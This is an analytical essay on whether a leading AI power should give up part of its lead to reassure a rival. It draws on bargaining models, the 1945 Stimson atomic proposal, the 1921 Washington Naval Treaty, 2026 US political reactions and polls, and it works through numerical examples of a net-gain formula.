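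The worked example from Fearon's model illustrates how much the leader could lose. The stakes total 5, and a war leaves each side with 1.5. When the leader makes the offer, it gives the rival 1.5 and keeps 3.5. But if the rival makes the demands and the leader can only accept or fight, the rival can demand up to 3.5, leaving the leader with 1.5. The leader does at least as well as in a war in both cases, so the ability to bind itself can hurt the leader only if the rival would have kept the peace for less.

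The rival could exploit the leader by bluffing. Suppose it threatens war unless the leader makes a further concession worth 0.5. The leader would lose 2 by fighting, so it should concede only if it thinks the threat is more than 25% likely to be real. If conceding would bring three more demands of the same size, the leader would lose as much by meeting all four as by fighting.

A leader can guard against this by choosing commitments that are useful for only one purpose. Suppose a third country holds some of the leader's chips and is allowed to destroy them if the leader breaks its word. If the agreement defines a breach as an armed attack on the rival or the overthrow of its government, the rival can't use the chips as leverage in a dispute over tariffs. Vague terms such as "hostile conduct" would invite the rival to use them that way. Patell and Guest likewise suggest that researchers focus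 on methods that apply specifically to reasonable demands.

The leader could also announce the full size of the sacrifice in advance and explain how it chose the figure. With a target such as a four-to-one ratio in computing power, both sides would know where to stop. The leader may be able to commit itself to refusing further demands, perhaps through a law that forbids transfers beyond that point. The rival would know that a legislature can change the law, but also that doing so would take time and might fail.

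The rival will still make demands. A ratio that once reassured it may later frighten it, for example if better methods let the leader do more with the same chips. A leader that refused every request to reconsider could provoke the attack it was trying to prevent. The leader needs to distinguish demands driven by new fears from those driven by new ambitions, and the most practical way is to ask what has changed in the balance of power since the last agreement.

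### Reassurance that weakens defence

A leader cannot fully protect its chips and also leave them exposed enough to reassure its rival. Mueller sees a similar conflict in sharing technology and being open about its development, which may make the rival less suspicious but also tend to make it more capable of attacking. Exposing a few data centres may achieve nothing, because vulnerability reassures the rival only if it believes it could do enough damage to deter the leader from misbehaving.

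The leader can at least limit what it exposes to an amount it could lose and still be safe. Suppose again that the leader has ten units of computing power and the rival has two, and that the leader considers itself safe with at least three times as much as the rival. It could place up to four units in another country, because if the rival destroyed them all, the ratio would still be six to two. If the rival could capture the chips in working order, the limit would fall to one unit, because its capture would leave nine against three. A reliable way to disable captured chips would therefore let the leader place four times as many abroad.

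Many protective measures don't involve this conflict. Mueller notes that most ways of protecting an AI industry, unlike tanks or missiles, give a state little offensive power, so they give a rival little reason to feel less secure. Spare data centres, better locks and the ability to trace attacks make the leader safer without directly threatening anyone. A leader that put these in place first could later risk exposing more of its chips.

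Patell and Guest discuss a more ambitious possibility, *active shields*, which are weapons with built-in limits on their use in attack. For example, a weapon might fire only after its sensors detected aggression. If most of the leader's arsenal worked this way, and the rival could verify it, the leader could defend itself without being able to strike first. But the rival might fool the sensors so that the weapons stayed locked during a real attack, and the leader might fool them to justify an attack of its own.

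A simpler limit would disable a weapon whenever it was inside the rival's territory. This limit would depend only on the weapon's location, which is much harder to dispute than who started a war. But the leader could not use the same weapon to retaliate there, and the threat of retaliation is much of what deters large attacks. The leader would have to keep enough unrestricted weapons to deter the rival, but not so many that the rival still feared a first strike.

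Patell and Guest also consider systems that would punish the leader automatically, for instance by cutting power to its military data centres if it struck first. This would be reassuring, but it would give the rival a new way to attack, since the rival might switch off American data centres by forging evidence of an American strike. The larger the penalty, the more the rival would gain from a successful forgery, so the leader should not let evidence it cannot trust trigger a penalty large enough to deter domination.

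## Why voters, legislators and firms resist paying in advance

A government may conclude that giving up some of its AI lead would make the country safer and still be unable to do so. In the United States, private companies own most of the AI chips, Congress controls spending, and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Companies answer to investors and legislators to voters, and both investors and voters would feel the losses immediately.

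### A visible cost and an invisible benefit

Suppose a sacrifice does a country 1 unit of harm and removes a 5% chance of a war that would do 100 units. The sacrifice prevents 5 units of harm on average, so it is well worth making. Voters would see the harm it did, but they couldn't tell whether it had prevented a war or whether, as in 95 cases out of 100, there would have been no war anyway. A president who made the sacrifice would therefore have no visible benefit to point to at the next election.

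The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a natural disaster but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about 15 dollars of later damage.

Giving up AI lead would also hurt a few organizations that know exactly what they would lose. A company that has to give up a fifth of its chips can calculate the lost revenue and hire lobbyists to prevent the loss. An army that was counting on those chips will object too. The benefit is spread over everyone who would have suffered in the war, and none of them has much reason to campaign for it.

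Even if a government overcomes this resistance, the next one may undo the policy. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Obama administration's 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In the worked example from Fearon's model, the leader has to cancel 0.225 of the planned power shift of 0.40 if the rival expects the change to last. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a later government will return to the full plan, the leader has to cancel 0.35. If the rival thinks the chance is above 58%, even cancelling the whole shift is not enough.

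These figures assume the reversal comes too suddenly for the rival to respond. A rival that saw it coming could still attack then, so it would ask for less now. Still, a larger sacrifice meets more opposition at home, which makes a reversal more likely and so increases the sacrifice the rival asks for.

### Stimson's proposal on the atomic bomb

In September 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Secretary of War Henry Stimson proposed giving up part of that lead. As recently as July, he had advised President Truman to go slowly on sharing until the Soviet Union had put its promised constitution into effect, and to look for ways to use the American head start to bring about reform.

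By 11 September Stimson had decided that such demands would only cause resentment. He proposed a direct approach to Moscow in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945). The United States would stop improving and making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed that none would use one without the others' consent. The three might also share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy.

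Stimson expected the Soviet Union to have its own bomb in four to twenty years whatever the United States did. He admitted the offer was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring that date a little closer. But he thought it more dangerous to keep negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because that would drive the Soviet Union to build a bomb in a spirit that ruled out any later agreement.

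The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September. According to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson told his colleagues that they had no secret to give away because it would come out anyway. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, saw no alternative to Stimson's approach. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, also sided with Stimson, but Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, and James Forrestal, the navy secretary, disagreed. Someone leaked the discussion, and the next day's newspapers reported a plan by Wallace to give the Soviet Union the secret of the bomb.

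Patterson supported Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* and pointed out that Stimson's recommendations did not include revealing how to make the atomic bomb. But in an August 1945 Gallup poll, more than seven in ten Americans wanted the United States to keep the secret, and only about one in seven wanted to put it under the control of the United Nations Security Council. A State Department record from October notes that all the scientists expected the secret to last only five to fifteen years. Voters were therefore defending as permanent a monopoly that the officials who wanted to trade it believed was temporary.

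In November, Bush and Groves (1945) proposed a much smaller concession in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. Both understood the weapon, since Vannevar Bush had run wartime research and General Leslie Groves had run the bomb project. They suggested that the United States keep making the explosive material but store it in bars instead of assembling it into bombs. International inspectors could later check the store. The United States would present this as "partial proof of our good will", and would lose only the ability to use the material without a period of preparation. It kept building bombs anyway.

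Truman instead joined the British and Canadian prime ministers in offering to share basic science, while withholding industrial details until there were enforceable safeguards. Even that worried senior senators, who protested before Secretary of State James Byrnes left for talks in Moscow in December. Notes of a cabinet meeting from around that time, also in the Truman Library, show how little the executive branch and Congress trusted each other. A congressional committee had leaked secret testimony, and the cabinet agreed that such committees should not know all the facts about the bomb. Truman said he himself did not know how many bombs the country had. Congress could hardly judge whether to give up part of the country's lead when the cabinet wanted to keep the size of that lead secret from it.

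Opinion hardened further against sharing after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill on atomic energy would have allowed fairly open sharing of information. The McMahon Act that Truman signed in August banned the exchange of information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress declared that enforceable safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

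### Why the atomic talks failed

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom many senators trusted, presented the American plan for international control to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the mines. No country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would wait until the system was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

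Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection before the United States gave up anything, because a president who needed the Senate could not easily offer to go first. To Moscow, the United States seemed to be keeping its monopoly and promising to share it later.

American politics does not explain why the Soviet Union wanted a bomb. On 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson's memorandum, the Soviet government set up a committee to build one as fast as possible under Lavrenti Beria, head of the NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry. Its spies had already obtained American designs. An agreement would also have required Stalin to let foreign inspectors into a closed country, and he showed no sign of willingness to do so. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, almost exactly four years after the memorandum, which was Stimson's lower estimate.

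The proposal would probably have failed even if the cabinet had adopted it. But the United States would have halted production only if the Soviet Union and Britain did too, so it would have lost little by making an offer that Stalin refused. Domestic resistance kept the country from testing Soviet intentions at little risk, though it probably didn't prevent an agreement.

### The navy that the United States agreed not to build

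A quarter of a century earlier, the United States had given up a naval lead it had nearly gained. It was building 15 battleships and battle cruisers that would have made its navy the strongest in the world. On 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened an international conference in Washington by offering to scrap all of them, along with 15 older battleships. The government had already spent more than $330 million on the unfinished ships. Hughes then told Britain and Japan what they should scrap in return.

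| Country | Tonnage Hughes proposed to scrap | Eventual limit on battleship tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 583,375 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 448,928 | 315,000 |

The final treaty was slightly less drastic. Japan insisted on keeping a new battleship, so the United States finished two of its own. The United States also turned two of the battle cruisers into aircraft carriers. It promised not to fortify Guam and the Philippines any further, which made it harder for an American fleet to attack Japan.

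The American navy's General Board, its senior advisory body, wanted to finish the ships, and many officers thought the promise on fortifications left the Philippines indefensible. Hughes had kept his offer secret from most of them until he announced it. Some Japanese admirals were just as angry, because they wanted 70% of the American tonnage rather than the 60% Japan accepted. American codebreakers had read a telegram from Tokyo allowing its delegates to settle for 60%, so Hughes knew roughly how little he could concede.

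The Senate approved the Washington Naval Treaty in March 1922 by 74 votes to 1. Congress had not wanted to pay for the ships the United States would scrap, and in 1921 the Senate had voted unanimously for talks on naval cuts. Britain and Japan would be scrapping ships too, and battleships were too large to hide. President Harding had also put Henry Cabot Lodge, his party's leading foreign-policy senator, and Oscar Underwood, the Democratic leader, on the delegation that negotiated the treaty. Senators objected more to future obligations than to losing ships. A companion treaty that committed the United States to consult Britain, Japan and France over disputes in the Pacific passed by only 67 votes to 27.

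Three American shipbuilding companies paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against a further agreement at the 1927 naval conference in Geneva. The public learned of this in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for unpaid fees. The conference failed, though mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers.

The Washington Naval Treaty's weak point was that it limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies soon competed in building them. A treaty signed in London in 1930 closed much of that gap. But the Japanese officers who had resented the limits gained influence, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and five years later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

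The treaty prevented a race in battleships for about 14 years. For much of that period, Congress did not fund a navy as large as the treaty allowed, so the treaty was often not what limited American shipbuilding. Critics could still say that the United States had weakened itself for the benefit of a future enemy.

This history suggests that Americans may accept a sacrifice, but the conditions were unusually easy. The ships would have cost taxpayers a great deal and earned nothing, whereas AI chips earn money for their owners. A rival can also hide an AI project much more easily than a battleship.

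### Washington's reaction to the 2026 proposals

The pacing proposals of September 2026 asked for less than Stimson or Hughes had. Amodei wanted to slow AI development without giving up the American lead. Trump still called the idea a conspiracy that benefited China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments were not much keener and said halting AI was not an option. Trump considered "a strong and smart president" the only guardrail AI needed (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*).

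House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted Congress to resist imposing an emergency moratorium, according to Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium would lose the country its edge over China, and that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. But he also supported independent auditors and more transparency from developers, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He rejected an international agency, yet expected Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another". Qi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they made while staying ahead of China.

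If leading politicians see a slowdown designed to preserve the American lead as a gift to China, they would be far more hostile to one designed to shrink that lead. These reactions came within days of Amodei's essay and less than two months before the midterm elections, so they may not last. Johnson's openness to auditors is perhaps the most useful of them, because a rival that doubts American restraint would also need someone to check it.

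The Trump administration has severely restricted an American AI company when it saw a concrete danger. In June 2026 it used export-control law to ban Anthropic's two most advanced models for a couple of weeks, fearing that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, as Garekar (2026) recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. That ban was brief and addressed a specific danger, whereas reassuring China would require an open-ended sacrifice to reduce a danger that few politicians mention.

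Congress has been moving to widen the US lead in chips. In July 2026, Seth reported that lawmakers were advancing bills to further restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In December, The Washington Sun reported that Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. Such a law would make it harder to transfer computing power later, since a president who wanted to offer chips might first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

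### Which firms would lose, and which would gain

Several heads of AI companies welcomed Amodei's essay within hours. Elon Musk agreed an hour after it appeared, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and then Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Mok, 2026). In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok does not doubt that the concern about safety is real, but warns that competition, money and politics also shape what these executives say in public.

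According to Garekar, David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, suspected "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer ones. Sacks also argued that developers had a selfish reason to slow down, because they would be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the risks were overblown.

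Each of these positions fits the speaker's business interests fairly well. They could still be right, but the pattern suggests that the form of a sacrifice would determine which companies opposed it.

| Sacrifice | Who would lose most | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of chips used for research | Developers that depend on having the best model | Customers, who would have more computing power available |
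| Limit on total computing power | Chipmakers and data-centre builders | People living near planned data centres |
| Transfer of chips to the rival | Developers that compete with the rival's companies | Chipmakers, if someone paid for the chips |
| Chips placed in a third country | The companies that own them | The host country |

Nvidia has long argued for selling more chips to China, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on them. A plan to supply China with computing power could therefore win over one of the main opponents of a slowdown and lose one of its main supporters.

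Agreement among most developers would not be enough either. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that some leading developers do not support pacing, and Leicht thinks a single major defector would leave almost as much risk as before. The president might also use antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to stop companies from coordinating. The problem is even worse when the aim is to reassure a rival, because the rival cares about the best American model, whichever company makes it.

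### What Americans tell pollsters

In polls, the public supports caution more than these politicians do. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. About four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and about one in ten preferred speed. But roughly four in five also thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both, and respondents did not have to choose between them in the survey.

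A 2024 poll of about 1,000 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, came closer to offering a choice. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. However, the question described the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Respondents who preferred it were choosing protection from rivals, and might well refuse to give them anything.

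Neither poll asked about shrinking the American lead so that China would believe a promise. The 1945 Gallup question is closer to that, and respondents clearly refused. The difference suggests that voters would accept a slowdown for their own safety much more readily than a concession to an adversary, even if the two policies were almost identical in practice. Public opinion may also have changed since 2025. Garekar reports that opinion on AI and data centres was worsening before the midterms and putting pressure on Congress to act.

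### Whether voters would punish a broken promise

If voters punished presidents severely for breaking promises to other countries, a promise would be somewhat credible by itself and the leading state could sacrifice less of its lead. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, using a 2014 online survey of 2,226 Americans. Respondents read about a president responding to one foreign country's invasion of another. 53% approved when the president threatened to send troops and then sent them, compared with 41% when the president promised to stay out and then sent troops. Breaking the promise therefore lowered approval by 12 percentage points.

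That penalty almost disappeared when the president gave a reason. Approval was 51% among respondents who read that new information had shown intervention to be in the national interest and that military experts agreed. A president who wanted to dominate a rival would surely claim to have such information.

Even the 12 points may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (Takei and Paolino, 2022) repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that a president lost no support by intervening after a promise to stay out. Both experiments also concerned sending troops to help the victim of an invasion, which many people would approve of. Using AI to override another country's sovereignty might anger voters much more, or it might please them if their own country gained.

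Other countries can also penalize a state that breaks its word by no longer believing it. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, studied this with 1,515 American adults. Each read about either China or Japan announcing a massive military build-up in the 2030s, and half also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Takei then asked how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future.

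| Country that builds up its forces | Fall on a four-point scale of belief | Fall in the share likely to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.40 | 18 percentage points |
| Japan | 0.16 | 5 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

A broken commitment hurt China, a US rival, considerably more than Japan, a US ally, but the damage was narrow. Takei also measured support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and in the people. Only three of the eight comparisons on these measures showed a clear fall, and China did no worse than Japan on them.

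Takei asked Americans to judge foreign governments, so the experiment cannot show whether they would punish their own for breaking a promise. It is better evidence of how China might react. If Chinese citizens judged the United States as these Americans judged China, they would be much less likely to believe American promises after a breach. But like other penalties for breaking promises, this loss of trust would matter least to a leading state with a decisive strategic advantage.

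The credibility of an American promise also depends on how the rival sees American voters. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans how people in another country would judge a leader who threatened an American base and then backed down. Respondents expected the leader's approval to drop by about 29 points, with little difference between democracies and dictatorships. The study tested threats rather than promises, and surveyed only Americans. But if Chinese officials reason the same way, they will not trust American promises more just because Americans can vote their president out.

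Judging by these experiments, voters resist making sacrifices in advance to back a promise and seem unlikely to punish a president much for breaking it, so a rival has good reason to ask for more than the president's word.

### How a government could reduce the resistance

A sacrifice is easier to defend at home if the rival visibly gives something up too. At the Washington Naval Conference, Hughes could show senators which British and Japanese ships would be scrapped. But proportional cuts would not narrow the AI lead. If the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, the ratio is still nine to one after both retire a third. To reassure China by narrowing the gap, the United States would have to give up a larger share of its computing power than China does. It would then need to show American voters something else in return, such as access for inspectors or an end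 to unauthorized distillation.

The government can also make its offer conditional, as both Stimson and Hughes did. If the rival refuses, the leading state has lost nothing and can tell its voters so.

The naval treaty won support in large part because it saved money, and a limit on data centres might also have appeal at home. Garekar reports that opinion on data centres is souring, so some voters might welcome a limit for reasons unrelated to reassuring China, whereas a transfer of chips to China would have no such appeal.

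Compensation moves the cost from companies to taxpayers. If the government paid chip owners a fair price for the chips they gave up, they would have less reason to lobby against the plan. The price would have to be high, because a developer in a close race values its chips for protecting its position as well as for what they cost. Sacks's point about liability suggests compensation that would take less public money. Congress could limit the liability of developers that accept a verified cap on research, and could exempt them from antitrust law while they coordinate. Limiting liability would also weaken one of their reasons to be careful, so the cap would have to improve safety more than the threat of lawsuits had.

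Legislation makes a sacrifice harder to reverse, which can reduce how much the leader has to sacrifice. In the worked example, if a law reduced the rival's estimate of the chance of reversal from 50% to 20%, the leader would have to cancel only about 0.26 of the power shift, down from 0.35. A president who acts alone avoids a fight with Congress but has to offer the rival more. Bringing senior members of both parties into the negotiations, as Harding did, may do more to protect the deal than any argument made to them afterwards, because the party out of power might later reverse it.

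Even broad agreement at home may not convince other countries. Cantrell's dissertation at Arizona State University examined whether political polarization makes a partner look unreliable and the public less willing to cooperate with it, and found mixed support. Legislation can also restrict sharing. After Congress passed the McMahon Act, no president could share industrial atomic information without congressional consent.

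### Reasons to think the resistance is sound

Those who refuse to give up part of an AI lead may be right. If the chance of a preventive attack is as low as Burdette and Demelash think, and nuclear weapons would still protect China, as Fearon argues, a large sacrifice would achieve very little. Voters who ignore the danger would then have reached the right conclusion without knowing either study.

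Past opponents of concessions also had valid concerns. Those who distrusted Stalin in 1945 were right that he meant to have the bomb, and the American officers who disliked the naval treaty were right that Japan would one day leave it. These facts support the demand that concessions be conditional and easy to check. They don't show that the offers were mistakes, since the 1945 offer would have sacrificed little and the naval treaty stopped an arms race for years.

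Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, identifies a loss that counting months or chips leaves out. He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open models on which everyone else builds. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. He argues that because nobody can recall an open model after release, Amodei's plan for inspections and tests would discourage American companies from releasing them and leave the developing world to Chinese suppliers. This is a good argument against restricting the release of models, but a weaker one against capping research or transferring chips, which need not stop an American company from publishing a model.

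Opponents can also fairly ask why the public should trust the people proposing the sacrifice. Executives who want a slowdown may profit from it, officials may misjudge the rival, and voters cannot check the intelligence behind either group's claims. In 1945 even the president did not know the size of the American atomic stockpile. If a legislature refuses to approve a sacrifice until someone has measured the lead and explained the amount to be given up, it is asking for information the government needs anyway.

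Resistance at home can even help the leading state in negotiations. If an American president can truthfully say that the Senate will accept only one set of terms, the president has a believable reason to refuse further demands. The advantage lasts only while some agreement could still pass. If the rival concludes that the Senate would reject any deal, it has no reason to hold back during the talks.

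## Working out the amount

A legislature that has to approve a sacrifice will want to know how the government chose its size. None of the studies discussed so far offers a way to calculate it, because each deals with only part of the problem. Fearon's model concerns attack, Stafford and Trager's concerns the race, and Parrack estimates what lost time would cost. The formula below is new here and deliberately simple. It adds the parts together to give the leader's net gain from a sacrifice of a given size:

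net gain = (fall in the probability of attack × damage from an attack) + (rise in the probability of acquiescence × value of acquiescence) − security cost of the lost lead − expected loss from exploitation.

### What goes into each term

Each term compares the sacrifice with giving up nothing, and all four must use the same unit. In the examples below, an attack and the war after it together do 100 units of damage, so losing 1 unit is as bad as a 1% chance of war.

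The value of acquiescence comes from reduced sabotage and more time for safety work. It must exclude the benefit of avoiding war, which the first term already counts. The two probabilities need not add up to 100%, because a rival may keep racing without attacking or acquiescing.

The leader's security loss is the protection it gives up against the rival and everyone else. If the leader uses a pause for safety work, it should subtract the value of that work from the loss, because it benefits from the work however the rival reacts.

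Exploitation is the additional harm if the rival takes the concession and gives nothing back, for example if it uses transferred chips for weapons. Multiply this harm by its probability, so that a one in five chance of losing 15 counts as 3. The months of lead given up belong under the security cost.

A leader can safely stop when the loss from giving up another month of its lead exceeds the benefit, but only if the benefits rise steadily. If there is no benefit until the fourth month, a leader that judges each month separately will never start, so it also has to compare the total benefit with the total loss.

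### An eight-month lead

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead. This is realistic, since *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The other numbers in this example are invented.

If the leader gives up four months of its lead, the risk of attack falls from 10% to 2% and the chance of acquiescence, which is worth 30, rises from 10% to 40%. Both probabilities change only when the sacrifice reaches four months, and they stay the same beyond that. The leader loses 1 for each of the first two months it gives up and 3 for each later month, because it becomes more exposed as the gap closes.

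| Months given up | Gain from fewer attacks | Gain from acquiescence | Cost of lost lead | Loss from exploitation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 3 | +6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 5 | −2 |

Giving up four months of lead is the best of these options, and giving up either two or six is worse than giving up nothing. More than half of the gain at four months comes from acquiescence, although the usual argument for a sacrifice is the danger of war.

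The result is sensitive to the risk of attack. If giving up four months of lead cuts that risk only from 3% to 1%, the first gain is 2 instead of 8 and the leader just breaks even. A leader that had already hardened its data centres might be in this position, because the hardening would have removed most of the danger. If the risk falls from 10% to 2% as before but the rival is no more likely to acquiesce, the leader has a net loss of 3. With both changes, the net loss is 9.

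The damage from war matters less if the sacrifice makes the rival more likely to acquiesce. Giving up four months of lead would then still break even with a war that did only 25 units of damage. Without the gain in acquiescence, the damage would have to be about 138 units.

The months in the table are months by which the rival actually catches up. At the rates in the example, the leader's loss from giving up six weeks of lead would be about 2.1, including exploitation. Its loss from the two or three days that Lifland estimated for Anthropic's six-week delay would be no more than about 0.15.

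### Why a token sacrifice can be worse than none

The jump at four months may look artificial, but a rival that chooses between attacking and waiting behaves in roughly this way. With the earlier figures for the game of Patell and Guest, it waits only if the chance of domination is no more than 10%. At first it sees a 60% chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage and a 50% chance that the leader would misuse it. Suppose each month of lead given up lowers the chance of an advantage by 10 percentage points. The chance of domination then falls from 30% to 25%, 20%, 15% and finally 10%. A rival that reasons this way would attack after each of the first three months just as it would have at the start. (The leader's own estimate of the risk starts at only 10% because it doubts that the rival sees things so darkly.)

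A small concession can even increase the danger. Patell and Guest discuss tighter oversight of the secret programmes that would develop AI-based weapons, and point out that the new rules could lead other countries to think such weapons are coming. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk. But if a two-month sacrifice alarmed the rival enough to raise the risk of attack from 10% to 11%, the leader would lose 4 instead of 3.

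Real governments contain people with different fears, so the response might be more gradual. The students in Abbink and colleagues' experiment did not all switch from fighting to accepting at the same point. If the benefits in the example grew evenly over the first four months, giving up two months would bring a net gain of 5.5, almost as much as the 6 from giving up four. A leader that didn't know which kind of rival it faced should still choose four months, since it gains 6 in both cases, while choosing two could bring a loss of 3.

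Spending the pause on safety work would also make a small sacrifice less wasteful. If each month of that work were worth 1.5, the leader would lose nothing overall from the first two months, even if the rival did not respond.

### The rival's minimum and the leader's maximum

The rival's minimum is the smallest sacrifice that changes its behaviour, which is four months in the example. The leader's maximum is the largest sacrifice whose benefits still cover its costs. If losses from exploitation grow evenly between the amounts in the table, the maximum is five and a half months, where the total cost reaches 17 and equals the benefit. Any sacrifice between these limits leaves the leader better off than making none, though the leader would prefer four months and the rival would prefer more.

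When the minimum exceeds the maximum, no bargain exists. The leader then does better to keep its lead and spend on hardening and deterrence.

| Case | Total benefit of a large enough sacrifice | Leader's maximum | Is a four-month bargain possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 17 | 5.5 months | Yes |
| Attack risk falls only from 3% to 1% | 11 | 4 months | Only just |
| No gain in acquiescence | 8 | 3.25 months | No |
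| Both changes | 2 | 1.3 months | No |

Politics can lower the leader's maximum. If the legislature would approve no more than three months, the bargain in the original example fails even though it would benefit the country. Other rivals also lower the maximum. If each month given up also weakened the leader against a third country, and this increased the leader's loss by 1 per month, the maximum would fall from 5.5 months to 4.4.

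The minimum can also exceed the maximum when states bargain over something both valuable and useful in war, and one cares more about the future than the other, a case Chadefaux studied. Suppose two states with an even chance of winning a war today are dividing a territory. The declining state will have no chance of winning later if it holds 80% or less of the territory, and its chance rises steadily from there to certainty at 100%. If they fight, each side loses the equivalent of 5% of what the whole territory is worth in one period. If both states value the future as much as the present, the declining state needs at least 82% of the territory now, and the rising state is willing to let it have up to 83%. If the rising state cares only about the present, it will give up no more than 55%, which is less than the declining state needs. A president thinking only about the next election could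 likewise reject a sacrifice that a more patient government would make.

The leader may be able to lower the rival's minimum without giving up more lead. In the example based on Patell and Guest's game, the rival waits once the chance of an advantage has fallen to 20%. If limits on the use of AI persuaded it that the chance of misuse was one in three instead of one in two, it would wait at 30%, and the leader would have to give up only three months of lead. The leader would lose 7 in total by doing so, and its net gain would rise from 6 to 10. It would gain 1 even in the case with no rise in acquiescence, where giving up four months was too much. Limits on use are weak evidence of good intentions by themselves, but they may be worth having if they let the leader keep the fourth month, which is the largest loss.

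### Small steps when the limits are unknown

The leader won't know the rival's minimum, and the rival has reason to exaggerate it. Suppose the minimum is equally likely to be two, four or six months, and everything else is as in the original example. The table compares five plans.

| Plan | Net gain if the minimum is 2 months | If it is 4 | If it is 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up 2 months at once | 14 | −3 | −3 | 2.7 |
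| Give up 4 months at once | 6 | 6 | −11 | 0.3 |
| Give up 6 months at once | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Give up 2 at a time until the rival responds | 14 | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| The same, but take everything back if 4 months bring no response | 14 | 6 | 0 | 6.7 |

Making the concession in steps yields more than twice the average gain of the best single offer. Being able to take it back adds a little more, provided that the loss from doing so is less than 2.

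Steps also help a leader that is unsure of its own maximum. Suppose it knows that the rival's minimum is four months but not whether it will lose 3 or 10 from each month it gives up after the second. If the two are equally likely, committing to all four months leaves it worse off by 1 on average. If giving up the first two months reveals which loss it faces, the leader can continue only if the loss is 3, and this plan leaves it better off by 1.5 on average.

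Some steps reduce the uncertainty without using up any lead. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying them, which it says would create "option value" for later cooperation. In the five-plan example, learning the rival's minimum in advance would be worth about 4 to a leader that could otherwise make only one offer. Amodei's September essay also starts with a step that would give up little lead, which is to have outside evaluators work inside each AI company. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate, and finally governments would try to include authoritarian states, though he allowed that the order might change. The evaluators would not reassure China by themselves, but a later limit would be hard to verify without something like them.

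The table assumes that the leader can tell when the rival has responded. Patell and Guest warn that it may not be obvious until too late whether an adversary finds a commitment credible. A period without an attack is weak evidence that the leader has met the rival's minimum. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 50% chance that it has, and the risk of attack is 2% if it has and 10% if it has not. A peaceful period then raises its estimate only to 52%. Seeing the rival acquiesce is much better evidence. If the rival acquiesces 40% of the time once its minimum is met and 10% of the time otherwise, the estimate rises from 50% to 80%. The leader should therefore tie each step to something it can observe, such as access for inspectors.

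A rival may also hold out for more. Once the leader has irreversibly given up four months, giving up two more would lose it 8 and could gain it 17, so it has reason to continue even though the full six months will leave it 2 worse off. A rival that would have been content with two months can therefore wait for all six. Announcing a stopping point that is hard to change would protect the leader here too.

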